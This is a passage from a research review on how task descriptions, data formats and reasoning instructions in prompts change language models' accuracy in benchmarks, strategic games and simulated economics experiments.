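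This suggests that drawing the map helped because it made the model work through where things were. Wong and colleagues also point out that the simulator's layout may have been unfamiliar. The two smaller models they tested gained little or nothing from drawing a map. A supplied representation did help in a Tower of Hanoi test. DeepSeek-R1-14B's average score rose from 0.35 with the full history of moves to 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with a correct summary from the simulator. The positions of the disks are all a player needs in that game, so a model given a correct summary doesn't have to reconstruct anything.

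Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, varied both how algebra problems were stated and how models solved them. They presented the problems as stories, equations in words and equations in symbols, and had five models either give the answer directly or write a program to compute it. Accuracy depended on the form of the problem whether or not the models wrote a program, though the gaps were modest on average. Writing a program didn't consistently narrow the gaps, and it widened them for Llama 3.3 70B.

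A direct test of decomposition would move the subgoals from the problem statement to the reasoning instruction. If accuracy rose as much as it did with the subgoals in the problem, the benefit would come from the guidance, wherever it appeared. If it rose less, the way the problem was stated would matter too.

### The format of structured data

Agents often rely on task descriptions much longer than a mathematics problem, such as a file that lists every table in a company's database, and developers have to choose a format for these files. McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, compared three common formats (YAML, Markdown and JSON) and TOON, a newer format designed to use fewer tokens, in 9,649 runs with 11 models. In most runs, the model had to write a database query that answered a question about a retailer.

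Among agents that looked up the information in files, accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with either JSON or TOON. These differences could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.484$). Accuracy varied far more between models, averaging 86.0% for the three strongest and 64.6% for the five open ones.

Some individual models were more sensitive to format. Llama 4 Maverick scored 71% with Markdown and 51% with JSON, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 86% and 92% across all formats. Each score comes from 100 queries, so differences of a few points mean little, but Maverick's 20-point gap is hard to dismiss as noise.

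The format also affected how models interpreted ambiguous questions. For example, a customer's state could mean the one in their home address or the one in the address recorded with the purchase. Models chose one particular reading 72% of the time with Markdown and 33% of the time with YAML. Opus chose the correct reading in every format. McMillan recommends adding a rule that settles such ambiguities, which would supply the missing fact so that the interpretation doesn't depend on the layout.

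TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML files, but agents used 38% more tokens with them on average. Each search returned denser text, and some models searched for patterns from formats they knew better. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches for a query that took three with YAML. McMillan deliberately gave no advice on how to search each format, and a few TOON examples in the prompt might have reduced token use.

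Format made a larger difference when Wong and colleagues tested open models on games. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt described the pegs in ordinary sentences and 0.22 when it showed them as a grid of numbers. Some models read −1, which marked an empty space, as a disk. Ordinary language was the most reliable format overall, although a few models did better with more structured descriptions.

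### Building a representation of many documents

Before changing the format, someone has to decide what to include. For a question about hundreds of documents, that decision is a large part of the task. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) presents R3CON, a system that builds a representation for each question before trying to answer it.

Their example uses *Dracula*, which Bram Stoker wrote as a collection of letters, diaries, newspaper cuttings and other documents. They split the novel into 46 documents and asked how many people Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they were. R3CON works in three stages:

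1. A model writes a note on what each document contributes to the question. It then rewrites every note after reading the notes on all the other documents.
2. The model designs a data structure for the question, such as a list of deaths with names and causes, and fills it in from the original documents.
3. A coding agent uses the notes and the data to produce an answer.

The second round of notes can change the meaning of a detail. A newspaper reports a dead man tied to a ship's wheel, and the first note doesn't name him. The ship's log records the captain's plan to tie his own hands to the wheel, so the second note on the newspaper report identifies the dead man as the captain. R3CON found all 13 victims, and none of the nine systems in the main comparison did.

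On CorpusQA, a benchmark of questions that each draw on hundreds of documents, R3CON scored 70.6% with the small open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The best of the nine other systems scored 50.8%. On a second benchmark, Loong, the scores were 37.4% and 29.0%. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, reached 70% on CorpusQA but cost 3.7 times as much as R3CON.

Theologitis and colleagues also changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

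| Version of R3CON | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| Without the notes | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Without the data structure | 63.2% | 33.0% |
| Same notes and data, but a direct answer instead of a coding agent | 65.4% | 40.2% |

Removing the notes hurt results far more than changing how the model reasoned over the finished representation. But this comparison doesn't cleanly separate description from reasoning, because writing the notes takes a lot of reasoning. By the time the coding agent starts, the notes already identify the captain as the man at the wheel.

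The notes are also specific to one question, so R3CON has to reread the documents for each new question. To rewrite a note, the model reads the notes on all the other documents, which must all fit in its context window. In these tests the notes came to only about 1% of the original text, but Theologitis and colleagues expect a collection as large as the open web to need a more selective method.

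## Telling the model how to reason in strategic games

A model can have all the rules of a game and still ignore the other players. To test whether advice can correct this, researchers can keep the rules the same and change only the reasoning guidance, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues did with restated problems. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, using a game where GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves but didn't act on the predictions.

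### Predicting the partner first

The game is the Battle of the Sexes, named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to watch football or ballet. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is player 1's points:

| | Player 2: football | Player 2: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

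People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns, so that each gets their favourite every other round. Akata and colleagues therefore paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. They called the options F and J to avoid associations with football or ballet, ran ten rounds, and included the history of play in every prompt.

If GPT-4 had matched the program in every round, it would have earned 10 points in five rounds and 7 in the other five, for a total of 85. Instead it chose its preferred option every time, matched in half the rounds and earned 50. The program earned 35, when it too could have had 85. GPT-4 did the same when Akata and colleagues reordered or relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, or presented the game as a cooking competition. When they changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 preferred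 the other option, it stuck to that one.

GPT-4 had recognized the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards as a player and from round 3 as an observer of the same game between two other players.

They then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain of thought. GPT-4 began alternating in round 5. If it had chosen its preferred option in every round until then, it would have earned 71 points. The instruction only guides the model's reasoning, since it adds no facts about the partner.

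It is less clear that prediction in particular made the difference. In the ordinary version, GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, so it wrote no reasoning. Social chain of thought told it to make a prediction and also let it write before choosing. A generic request to reason step by step would have been a useful control.

Akata and colleagues also changed GPT-4's play by adding facts to the task description. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 cooperated again. When they instead told it exactly what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points.

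### Trials with people

A program that alternates is a very predictable partner. For a harder test, Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people online, who each played both games for ten rounds against GPT-4. Some faced the ordinary version and others the version with social chain of thought. Akata and colleagues told them that the opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, although it was always GPT-4. The table gives standardised regression estimates, which are positive if the outcome was higher with social chain of thought:

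| Outcome | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: participant's score | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 |
| Battle of the Sexes: both chose the same option | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: participant's score | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperated | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 |

The guidance clearly helped people and GPT-4 coordinate. Participants were also more likely to think the prompted version was human (estimate 0.54). The published interval for that estimate, 0.05 to 0.42, is probably a copying error, because it doesn't contain the estimate and is identical to the interval for joint cooperation.

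The method worked less well on open models. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish predicting what a partner will do from choosing a good response. They had models play against partners who made the same move for 100 rounds. In rock, paper, scissors, Llama 2 70B predicted the partner's move with 97% accuracy but scored almost a full point per round below the best possible play, about the same as choosing at random.

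In the Battle of the Sexes, Llama 3 70B lost 1.39 points a round when it answered directly, 2.48 with generic step-by-step reasoning, and 1.61 with a version of social chain of thought. Another model, Mixtral, did slightly better with generic reasoning than with the social version. Llama 3 still lost 1.34 points a round when the prompt included the partner's actual next move, so better predictions would not have solved its problem. A simple learning algorithm that was not given the payoffs at the start lost only 0.21.

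Newer models still have some difficulty coordinating. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same open-weight model played single rounds of the Battle of the Sexes without communicating and scored below the game-theoretic benchmark. Affonso (2026) measured coordination rates of 0.62 to 0.85 across 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

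### A refund bonus as a sign of quality

Kong and colleagues tested more elaborate guidance on a crowdfunding game from *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024). A crowdfunded project usually goes ahead only if enough people invest. A refund bonus is an extra payment that the entrepreneur promises investors in case the project fails to raise enough money.

In the game, two inventors each have one invention, which is either good or bad, and two investors each decide whether to put $1 into it. The project goes ahead only if both invest. Inventors know the quality of their own invention, but investors don't. If an invention is bad, each investor has a 25% chance of receiving a negative report that reveals this. Good inventions never produce a report. An investor's dollar turns into the following totals:

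| | Good invention | Bad invention |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | $4.00 | $0.00 |
| Only this investor invests, no bonus | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Only this investor invests, with bonus | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| The investor keeps the dollar out | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Kong and colleagues summarise the payoffs as $3 for a good project and $1.50 for the safe option. These figures are correct, but they are gains on top of the original dollar, so the safe option leaves an investor with $2.50 in total. A sole investor whose project fails has a total of $2, including the bonus, which is 50 cents less. Comparing that $2 with the $1.50 gain would wrongly make the failed investment look better than the safe option.

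An inventor starts with $1.50 and earns another $2 if both investors invest. When only one invests, the inventor pays the $1 bonus if there is one. The bonus is riskier for an inventor with a bad project because a negative report may deter one of the two investors. Suppose that everyone who sees a bonus and no negative report invests. An inventor with a good project then gains $2 and never pays the bonus. With a bad project, the chance that both invest is 0.75², or 56.25%, and the chance that exactly one invests is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. The expected gain is 0.5625 × 2 − 0.375 × 1, or $0.75.

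Since this is still a gain, inventors with bad projects would sometimes copy the signal. Cason and colleagues show that the only equilibrium with any investment is partially separating. Inventors with good projects always offer the bonus, and those with bad projects offer it five times in nine. Investors who see a bonus and no negative report invest two-thirds of the time.

### What an investor should conclude

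Three in seven inventions are good. A good invention never produces a negative report, and an investor looking at a bad one has a 75% chance of not getting a report. By Bayes' rule, an investor who has received no report should therefore conclude

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{\frac{3}{7} \times 1}{\frac{3}{7} \times 1 + \frac{4}{7} \times \frac{3}{4}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The instructions for participants state this result. What they leave out is how often each kind of inventor offers a bonus, and an investor needs those rates to draw any conclusion from one. With invented rates of 60% for good inventions and 20% for bad ones, a bonus raises the chance of a good invention to

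$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{no report, bonus}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{3}{4}$$

With the same rates, the absence of a bonus lowers the chance to one-third. If a coin toss decides who offers a bonus, the two rates are equal and the chance stays at one-half.

The difference affects the decision. If the other investor invests unless they get a negative report, then investing in a project with a bonus returns $4 if the project is good and an average of $0.50 (0.25 × $2) if it is bad. At a 50% chance that the project is good, the expected return is $2.25, which is less than the safe $2.50. At 75%, it is about $3.13. Investing matches the safe return at about 57%.

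Cason and colleagues tested this with 168 students at Purdue University in 14 groups of 12. In eight groups, inventors chose whether to offer a bonus. In the other six, the computer assigned bonuses at random. Inventors who had the choice offered a bonus for 70% of good inventions and 31% of bad ones, so an invention with a bonus would have about a 70% chance of being good. Good inventions raised the money 45.9% of the time in these groups, compared with 17.5% when bonuses were random. For bad inventions, the rates were nearly equal, at 12.7% and 13.5%.

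### GPT-4o with three prompts

Kong and colleagues simulated 40 groups of 12 in each condition, with eight rounds per subject, and again compared three prompts. The context formation text described how each condition determines bonuses. The navigation text told subjects to state their priors and likelihoods, compute the posterior with Bayes' rule, and compare the expected values of both actions.

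They compared funding success using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the groups and checks whether those in one condition tend to rank higher. A positive $z$ means that good inventions did better when inventors chose the bonuses, as in the human experiment.

| Participants | $z$ | Implied chance that a chosen-bonus group beats a random-bonus group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.10 | 100% |
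| GPT-4o, baseline | −4.27 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, context formation | −5.06 | 17% |
| GPT-4o, formation and navigation | 2.45 | 66% |

The last column makes the results easier to compare, because the largest possible $z$ depends on the number of groups. If $U$ is the number of pairs in which the chosen-bonus group did better, then

$$z = \frac{U - n_1 n_2 / 2}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2 (n_1 + n_2 + 1)/12}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of groups in the two conditions. All eight of the human groups with chosen bonuses beat all six with random ones, so $U$ was 48 and $z$ was 3.10, the maximum for groups of that number. With 40 groups on each side, the maximum is 7.70. The percentages assume that the simulation's test compared group averages and that there were few ties. On that reading, 2.45 is a much weaker effect than 3.10, although the two numbers look similar.

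The written reasoning suggests why the baseline result was backwards. Simulated inventors with good inventions noted that theirs would never draw a negative report, and concluded that they didn't need a bonus. Kong and colleagues call this inference incorrect. The premise is true under the rules, but the conclusion is wrong because investors who receive no report still have only an even chance of a good invention. Inventors therefore rarely offered a bonus when they had the choice. In the other condition, the coin toss gave a bonus to half of the good inventions. Investors treated a bonus as extra money whatever its source, so good inventions did better with random bonuses.

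Context formation hardly changed this reasoning. It gave subjects an explicit comparison of the two ways of assigning bonuses, but they still drew no conclusion about quality from the difference. With the navigation text, inventors paid less attention to the negative report and began to treat the bonus as a way to influence investors. Inventors and investors both compared expected payoffs instead of reading single figures off the payoff table.

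Kong and colleagues say they compared good inventions that offered a bonus, but the human $z$ of 3.10 covers all good inventions. Their explanation of the baseline result, that too few good inventions had bonuses, also makes sense only if the test covered all good inventions. As in the purchasing game, they didn't test navigation alone. This matters more here because context formation alone brought no improvement, so the Bayes' rule instruction might have worked just as well without it.

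### When the guidance contains the theory

Kong and colleagues take the navigation text from a study's own explanation of its result, a method that could be called circular. Cason and colleagues had already proved that bonuses can raise investment among people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and compare expected payoffs, and the navigation text told simulated investors to do both. Cason and colleagues needed human participants because real people might not reason this way, but the instruction largely removes that possibility from the simulation.

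Kong and colleagues have a partial defence, because the navigation text never mentions bonuses and is the same in both conditions. The rules don't state how often inventors offer bonuses either, so GPT-4o had to infer that an inventor with a bad project has more to lose. The result shows that GPT-4o can carry out the theory's reasoning when instructed to, which it failed to do unprompted, but it is little evidence that people reason that way.

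The guidance also differs between the games, which adds to the problem. In the purchasing game, it was to update beliefs with a mix of reasoning and intuition, while here it was to calculate explicitly. Both games involve inferring hidden quality from someone else's behaviour, so it isn't obvious why they need different advice. A researcher who already knows the published answer could try several wordings and keep the one that reproduces it.

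Akata and colleagues' guidance is less open to this objection. "Predict your partner's move" doesn't contain the idea of taking turns, and the same advice would lead to different play against a partner who always chose ballet. The trials also measured success with real people, who could have refused to coordinate.

Researchers could test directly for circularity in the crowdfunding game by prompting GPT-4o with a rival theory. Under one such theory, investors see a bonus only as insurance against failure, so they respond to chosen and random bonuses alike. Researchers could write navigation text for that theory ("consider how much of your money is protected if the project fails") and rerun the simulation. If GPT-4o then responded equally to both kinds of bonus, its answers would depend on which theory was in the prompt, and the simulation couldn't help researchers choose between the two.

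### Matching outcomes and matching reasoning

People rarely apply Bayes' rule explicitly, and the students' choices suggest that many weren't doing anything equivalent. When bonuses were random, investors who calculated carefully would have kept their money. Yet those who saw a random bonus and no negative report invested 59% of the time and earned an average of $1.99, less than the safe $2.50. Inventors with good projects earned $2.39 when they offered a bonus and $1.65 when they didn't, but they still failed to offer one 30% of the time.

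Cason and colleagues find the investors' behaviour consistent with noisy choice, in which people make mistakes more often when those mistakes cost them less. Participants also played 40 rounds with bonuses, so some may have come to favour projects with a bonus because those had paid off before, without thinking about why inventors offered one.

Investors who calculated perfectly and played the equilibrium would fund 44.4% of good inventions when bonuses were chosen and none when they were random. The students funded 45.9% and 17.5%. Both patterns would pass Kong and colleagues' test, even though they come from different ways of deciding. Kong and colleagues report a test statistic for each prompt but no funding rates, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4o reproduced the students' mistakes or only the direction of the effect.

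They do consider the reasoning when they assess another model, Claude Sonnet 4. It reproduced the published result with the baseline prompt, but they conclude that it still needed context formation because its written reasoning differed from the way people decide. By that standard, GPT-4o's explicit Bayesian calculation should count against its success too.

Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model decides. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Against opponents who always made the same move in rock, paper, scissors, it scored only 0.07 points a round less than perfect play. But when asked to predict those moves, it was right 64% of the time, and the best responses to its predictions would have scored 0.54 points a round less than perfect play. It evidently wasn't basing its moves on the predictions it gave when asked.

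For some purposes, a simulation only needs to match the outcome. A crowdfunding site that wants to know whether voluntary bonuses help good projects may not care how investors think. The reasoning matters once the site changes the rules. If it raised the bonus to $1.60, a sole investor would end up with $2.60, more than the safe option pays. People who calculate might then seek out projects they expect to fail, while people who rely on past experience might take many rounds to notice the opportunity. A simulation that matched the original experiment through the wrong reasoning could therefore badly mispredict what investors do under the new rules.

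### Guidance for new experiments

Kong and colleagues acknowledge that a new experiment needs a different approach, because its purpose is to test whether a proposed mechanism is real. They suggest basing the navigation text on that mechanism or on pilot studies, such as recordings of people thinking aloud, and then refining the text as results come in.

Thinking aloud is the best part of this proposal because it provides evidence about reasoning that doesn't come from the theory. In the crowdfunding game, a pilot could show whether investors talk about the inventor's motives or only about the extra dollar. Basing the text on the mechanism under investigation would make the simulation circular again. Such a simulation can still help check what the theory predicts, but it can't show whether the theory is true of people.

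If researchers revise the text enough times, they can probably get a simulation to match almost any pilot, so a match with the data they used for the revisions means little. They could instead develop the text using a pilot with random bonuses, freeze the wording, and publish a prediction for chosen bonuses before anyone plays that version.

Giving every simulated subject the same guidance may also miss differences in how people reason. When inventors chose the bonuses, nearly half of the students invested at least 90% of the time if they saw a bonus, and few invested at close to the equilibrium rate of two-thirds. A pilot could identify several ways of reasoning and how common each one is, and researchers could then assign guidance to simulated subjects in the same proportions. This would require more pilot participants, which would reduce the savings from using simulated subjects.

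## Reasoning instructions as models improve

GPT-4o treated a refund bonus as a sign of quality only when the prompt told it to use Bayes' rule. GPT-4o predates models trained to reason at length, which may not need such instructions.

Asking a model to reason in writing became common practice in 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues put worked solutions in the prompt's examples, and models then wrote out their own steps before answering. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues used no examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Both teams reported that larger models gained more. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reviews such claims and reports that Wei's team found the method helped only at around 100 billion parameters and hurt most models with fewer than 10 billion.

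Developers then began training models to reason in writing. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) traces this development from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1, which brought the same kind of reasoning to models with public weights. *Exstill* (2026) notes that o1 learned during training to try different strategies and recognise its own mistakes. Asking such a model to think step by step may add little.

### What counts as a direct answer

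Researchers usually measure the benefit of step-by-step prompting by comparing it with a prompt that asks only for the answer. But the model may reason under either prompt. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed, nothing prevented this.

They therefore tested two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only the final answer, without any working. For a forced answer, they also wrote the opening of the reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens. They ran 29 open-weight models with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. On two mathematics benchmarks, on average, 43% of requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and about two-thirds of those long answers contained a genuine reasoning step. When they forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", the models still gave long answers a third of the time.

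The unrequested reasoning helped. On the competition problems where the models wrote long answers when asked to think step by step, they were right 46.9% of the time with that request, 38.0% without it, and 17.7% when forced to answer at once.

Let $C$ be a model's accuracy with step-by-step prompting, $F$ its accuracy with forced answers, and $w$ the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers score like reasoned ones and short answers like forced ones, accuracy with requested answers is $R \approx wC + (1-w)F$. The measured gain is then

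$$C - R \approx (1 - w)(C - F)$$

Ariel and colleagues checked this on Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, step-by-step prompting gained 16.0 points over forced answers, and $w$ was 79%. The formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over requested answers, and the actual gain was 2.7. The instruction changed little because the model was mostly reasoning already, so the 2.7-point gain understates how much reasoning helps the model.

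The choice of baseline can even reverse the relationship between ability and benefit. On grade-school mathematics, more accurate models gained less from step-by-step prompting when it was compared with requested answers, but more when it was compared with forced answers. Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply can itself change how the model answers. Still, a finding that newer models gain less from reasoning instructions may mean only that they already reason without them.

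A worked example can still influence how a model reasons after its steps are deleted and only the answer is kept. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before each grade-school problem in the same experiment, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points among forced answers and lowered it by 5.7 points among requested ones. They evidently taught the models something about the task, but also showed them how to answer without reasoning first.

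### Rules that helped one model and hindered another

More detailed guidance can lose its value and even do harm. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested three prompts on grade-school word problems. The first contained only the question. The second added "Let's think step-by-step" and asked for a clear final answer. The third, which Khan calls "Sculpting", cast the model as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and told it to show every step, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and not use outside common sense.

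| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.0% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.4% |
| Step by step with strict rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.0% |

Khan uses the term "Prompting Inversion" for the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5, in which strict rules that helped the older model held back the newer one. One problem shows how the rules could help GPT-4o. A host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She invites 16 guests, so she needs 12 bags. With the plain step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests a second time and answered nine. With the strict rules, it applied only the stated ratio.

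GPT-5 took the same rules too literally. In one problem, a $40 shirt was 25% off, with another 10% off the sale price. The answer is $27, but GPT-5 stopped at $30, on the grounds that the problem never gave the sale price as a number. In another, a girl sold lemonade at $2 a cup on Monday and "at the same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 replied that this might mean she took in the same total both days, so the problem had no definite answer.

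The evidence that the plain instruction beats the strict rules on GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that the rules beat it on GPT-4o. On GPT-4o, the two prompts gave different results on only four problems, all in favour of the rules. If the prompts were equally good, all four would favour the same prompt one time in eight. On GPT-5, the plain instruction led by 31 problems over the full benchmark, which is hard to explain by chance. It is less certain which model this was, because Khan's version label for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before the GPT-5 version that Kong and colleagues used. Some of the examples also don't fit the argument. In one supposed failure of the plain prompt, a problem about a man running sprints, the model got the right answer.

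The title overstates the result, because the plain instruction was still the best of the three prompts on GPT-5. Its 2.4-point lead over the bare question may also be partly due to scoring. When a reply had no marked final answer, the scoring program took the last number in it. In Khan's example, it would extract 40 from "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)". The bare question didn't ask for a clear final answer, so its replies were more likely to be scored incorrectly in this way.

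The strict rules are reasoning guidance, but they also rest on the false assumption that the problems need no common sense. A reader has to know what a sale price is. GPT-5 may have done worse only because it followed a bad instruction more faithfully than GPT-4o did. If so, the result shows that guidance can hurt when it doesn't suit the task, but gives little evidence about whether capable models can use guidance that does.

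### Which models needed guidance in the strategic games

Kong and colleagues ran their three prompts on three reasoning models as well as GPT-4o. The table shows the least that each model needed, on top of the baseline prompt, to reproduce the human finding in the purchasing and crowdfunding games:

| Model | Purchasing game | Crowdfunding game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Description and guidance | Description and guidance |
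| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking mode | Description and guidance | Nothing |
| GPT-5 | Description | Description |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Description | Description |

When the prompt added a description of the experimental conditions but no guidance on how to reason, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the human findings in both games, while GPT-4o matched them in neither. Kong and colleagues infer that stronger reasoning models can often find a suitable way to reason once they have an accurate understanding of the task.

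Without the description, the reasoning models failed in five of six cases, even though the baseline prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and they had been trained to reason anyway. In those five cases, more reasoning ability didn't make up for whatever the description supplied. In the sixth, Claude passed the crowdfunding game, but Kong and colleagues discount that pass because of the reasoning Claude wrote. They don't report whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in a human way when those models passed.

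Claude, also a reasoning model, still needed the advice about beliefs and cues in the purchasing game, so training to reason doesn't reliably replace guidance. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 can't isolate the effect of that training, because the models differ in many other ways, including their training data. A cleaner test would run all the prompts on one model with its reasoning mode on and off, which the Qwen3 models allow. If the guidance mattered only with the mode off, reasoning would be the likely explanation.

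Unlike Khan's strict rules, added guidance never turned a pass into a failure. But the table records only passes and failures, so guidance could have made a model's behaviour less human without changing the recorded result.

### The car wash problem

A question that went round the internet in early 2026 points the other way, towards guidance as the main remedy. If the car wash is 100 metres away, should someone who wants a clean car go there on foot or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials each:

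| Added to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and user profile | 6 of 20 |
| Role and reasoning framework | 17 of 20 |
| Role, framework and profile | 19 of 20 |
| Role, framework, profile and further context | 20 of 20 |

The STAR framework, which comes from job interviews, required the model to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The profile described the task by stating that the user, Sarah, was at home and that her 2022 Honda Civic was in the driveway. The further context included why the car needed a wash.

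Jo credits the framework with 85 percentage points, the profile with 10 and the further context with 5. These shares depend on the order in which the parts were added. If the profile had been added first, it would have received 30 points and the framework 65. Averaging the two orders gives the framework 75 points and the profile 20, so the framework's share is still much larger, but the profile's doubles. The further context was only ever added last, when 19 of 20 answers were already right, so it couldn't have added more than 5 points however useful it was. Those 5 points are a difference of one trial, and even the whole rise from 17 to 20 correct could easily be chance.

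The comparison also depends on which facts went into the profile. It included Sarah's car model, which is irrelevant, but left the language model to infer that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. A prompt that stated this might have scored 100% without a framework. The experiment shows that this framework beat this profile, which is a weaker claim than Jo's conclusion that how a model processes information matters more than how much it receives.

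The model already had the relevant knowledge. When it answered the bare question wrong, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. This follow-up hints heavily at the answer but adds no new fact. The framework probably worked in a similar way. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

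This result counts against the claim by Kong and colleagues that guidance helps only once a model has an accurate representation of the task. The framework contained no facts about cars, yet it led the model to form a better representation. One riddle on one model can't refute the claim in general, but it does show that the right instruction can correct a model's representation of a task as well as guide reasoning within it.

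### The same framework inside a longer prompt

Jo had first encountered the problem while testing an interview-coaching product whose prompt contained the STAR framework. In a follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question. With the first study's short prompt, which contained only the role and framework, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials of a verification run. With the same framework inside the product's own prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

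Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which could push the model to answer before it reasons. In one informal test, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk.", worked through the framework, and ended by recommending driving. This fits how models generate text, since reasoning can't influence an answer that comes before it.

The trials fit the explanation less well. If the model had reasoned correctly but too late, its replies should have mentioned that the car needed to be there, but Jo's automatic check found no such mention in any of the 20 replies with the first profile. The long prompt also specified answers of 30 to 60 words and cast the model as a job candidate. The model may have had too few words to work through the framework, or it may have treated the framework as a way to structure interview answers. Moving or deleting one instruction at a time would help separate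 these possibilities.

The follow-up did not test the bare question on Sonnet 4.6, so its results don't show how much of the perfect score came from the framework. Jo also ran the model with extended thinking off. With it on, the model could reason before it replies, so an answer-first style might do less damage.

### From wording to settings

Developers' advice has changed along with the models. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that putting examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, and recommended leaving them out. OpenAI's reasoning models now have an effort setting that runs from "none" to "max", and Google's Gemini has a thinking level whose lowest setting keeps delay and cost down. *Exstill* describes both as the same tradeoff, in which the user gets a better answer by using more tokens and waiting longer.

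Accounts differ on whether users can turn reasoning off completely. Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer allow this, which seems to conflict with an OpenAI setting called "none". The option may exist only on some models.

An effort setting can replace a general request to think step by step, since both mainly affect how much the model reasons, but not advice about what to consider, such as a partner's likely move or what can be inferred from a queue. Anthropic's 2025 guide to context engineering still recommends heuristics in the system prompt, and a higher effort level doesn't make them redundant.

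Guidance can also make reasoning shorter. In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) steered reasoning models by automatically inserting phrases at points where a new step began, such as "Next" to move the argument forward or "Putting it together" to prompt a summary. On six mathematics and science benchmarks, the method cut the chain of thought to 40–50% of its usual length, with accuracy about the same or better.

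A fixed sequence of phrases shortened the reasoning on easy problems but lowered accuracy on hard ones. The more successful version wrote several possible next steps, including the model's own, and chose among them using a score for confidence and depth, so some of its success came from this selection. This resembles Khan's result, in that a rigid procedure did the most harm where the model needed to depart from it.

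### Tests on models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have tested the full split between task description and reasoning guidance on a model released in 2026. Kong and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer studies mostly vary the reasoning guidance and keep the task description fixed. Two that Ariel and colleagues list suggest that prompting techniques now matter less. In one, on programming, structured prompts helped newer GPT models little or even lowered their accuracy, while examples still helped Qwen models. In the other, prompting techniques brought small gains, while switching on a model's reasoning mode added 2 to 13 points.

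*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) reports the closest test, in which ten models planned simulated chemistry experiments. Each model had to find out which of 20 possible mechanisms a reaction followed. It chose the starting concentrations for up to five experiments, and after each one it was shown how well every mechanism fitted the data so far. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and older ones such as GPT-4o.

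A good experiment is one where the remaining candidate explanations predict different results. For one reaction, a model proposed starting with very little raw material, because the reaction would then stall under one candidate mechanism but continue under two others. Another response identified the same candidates but proposed adding some finished product, which had little to do with how they differed.

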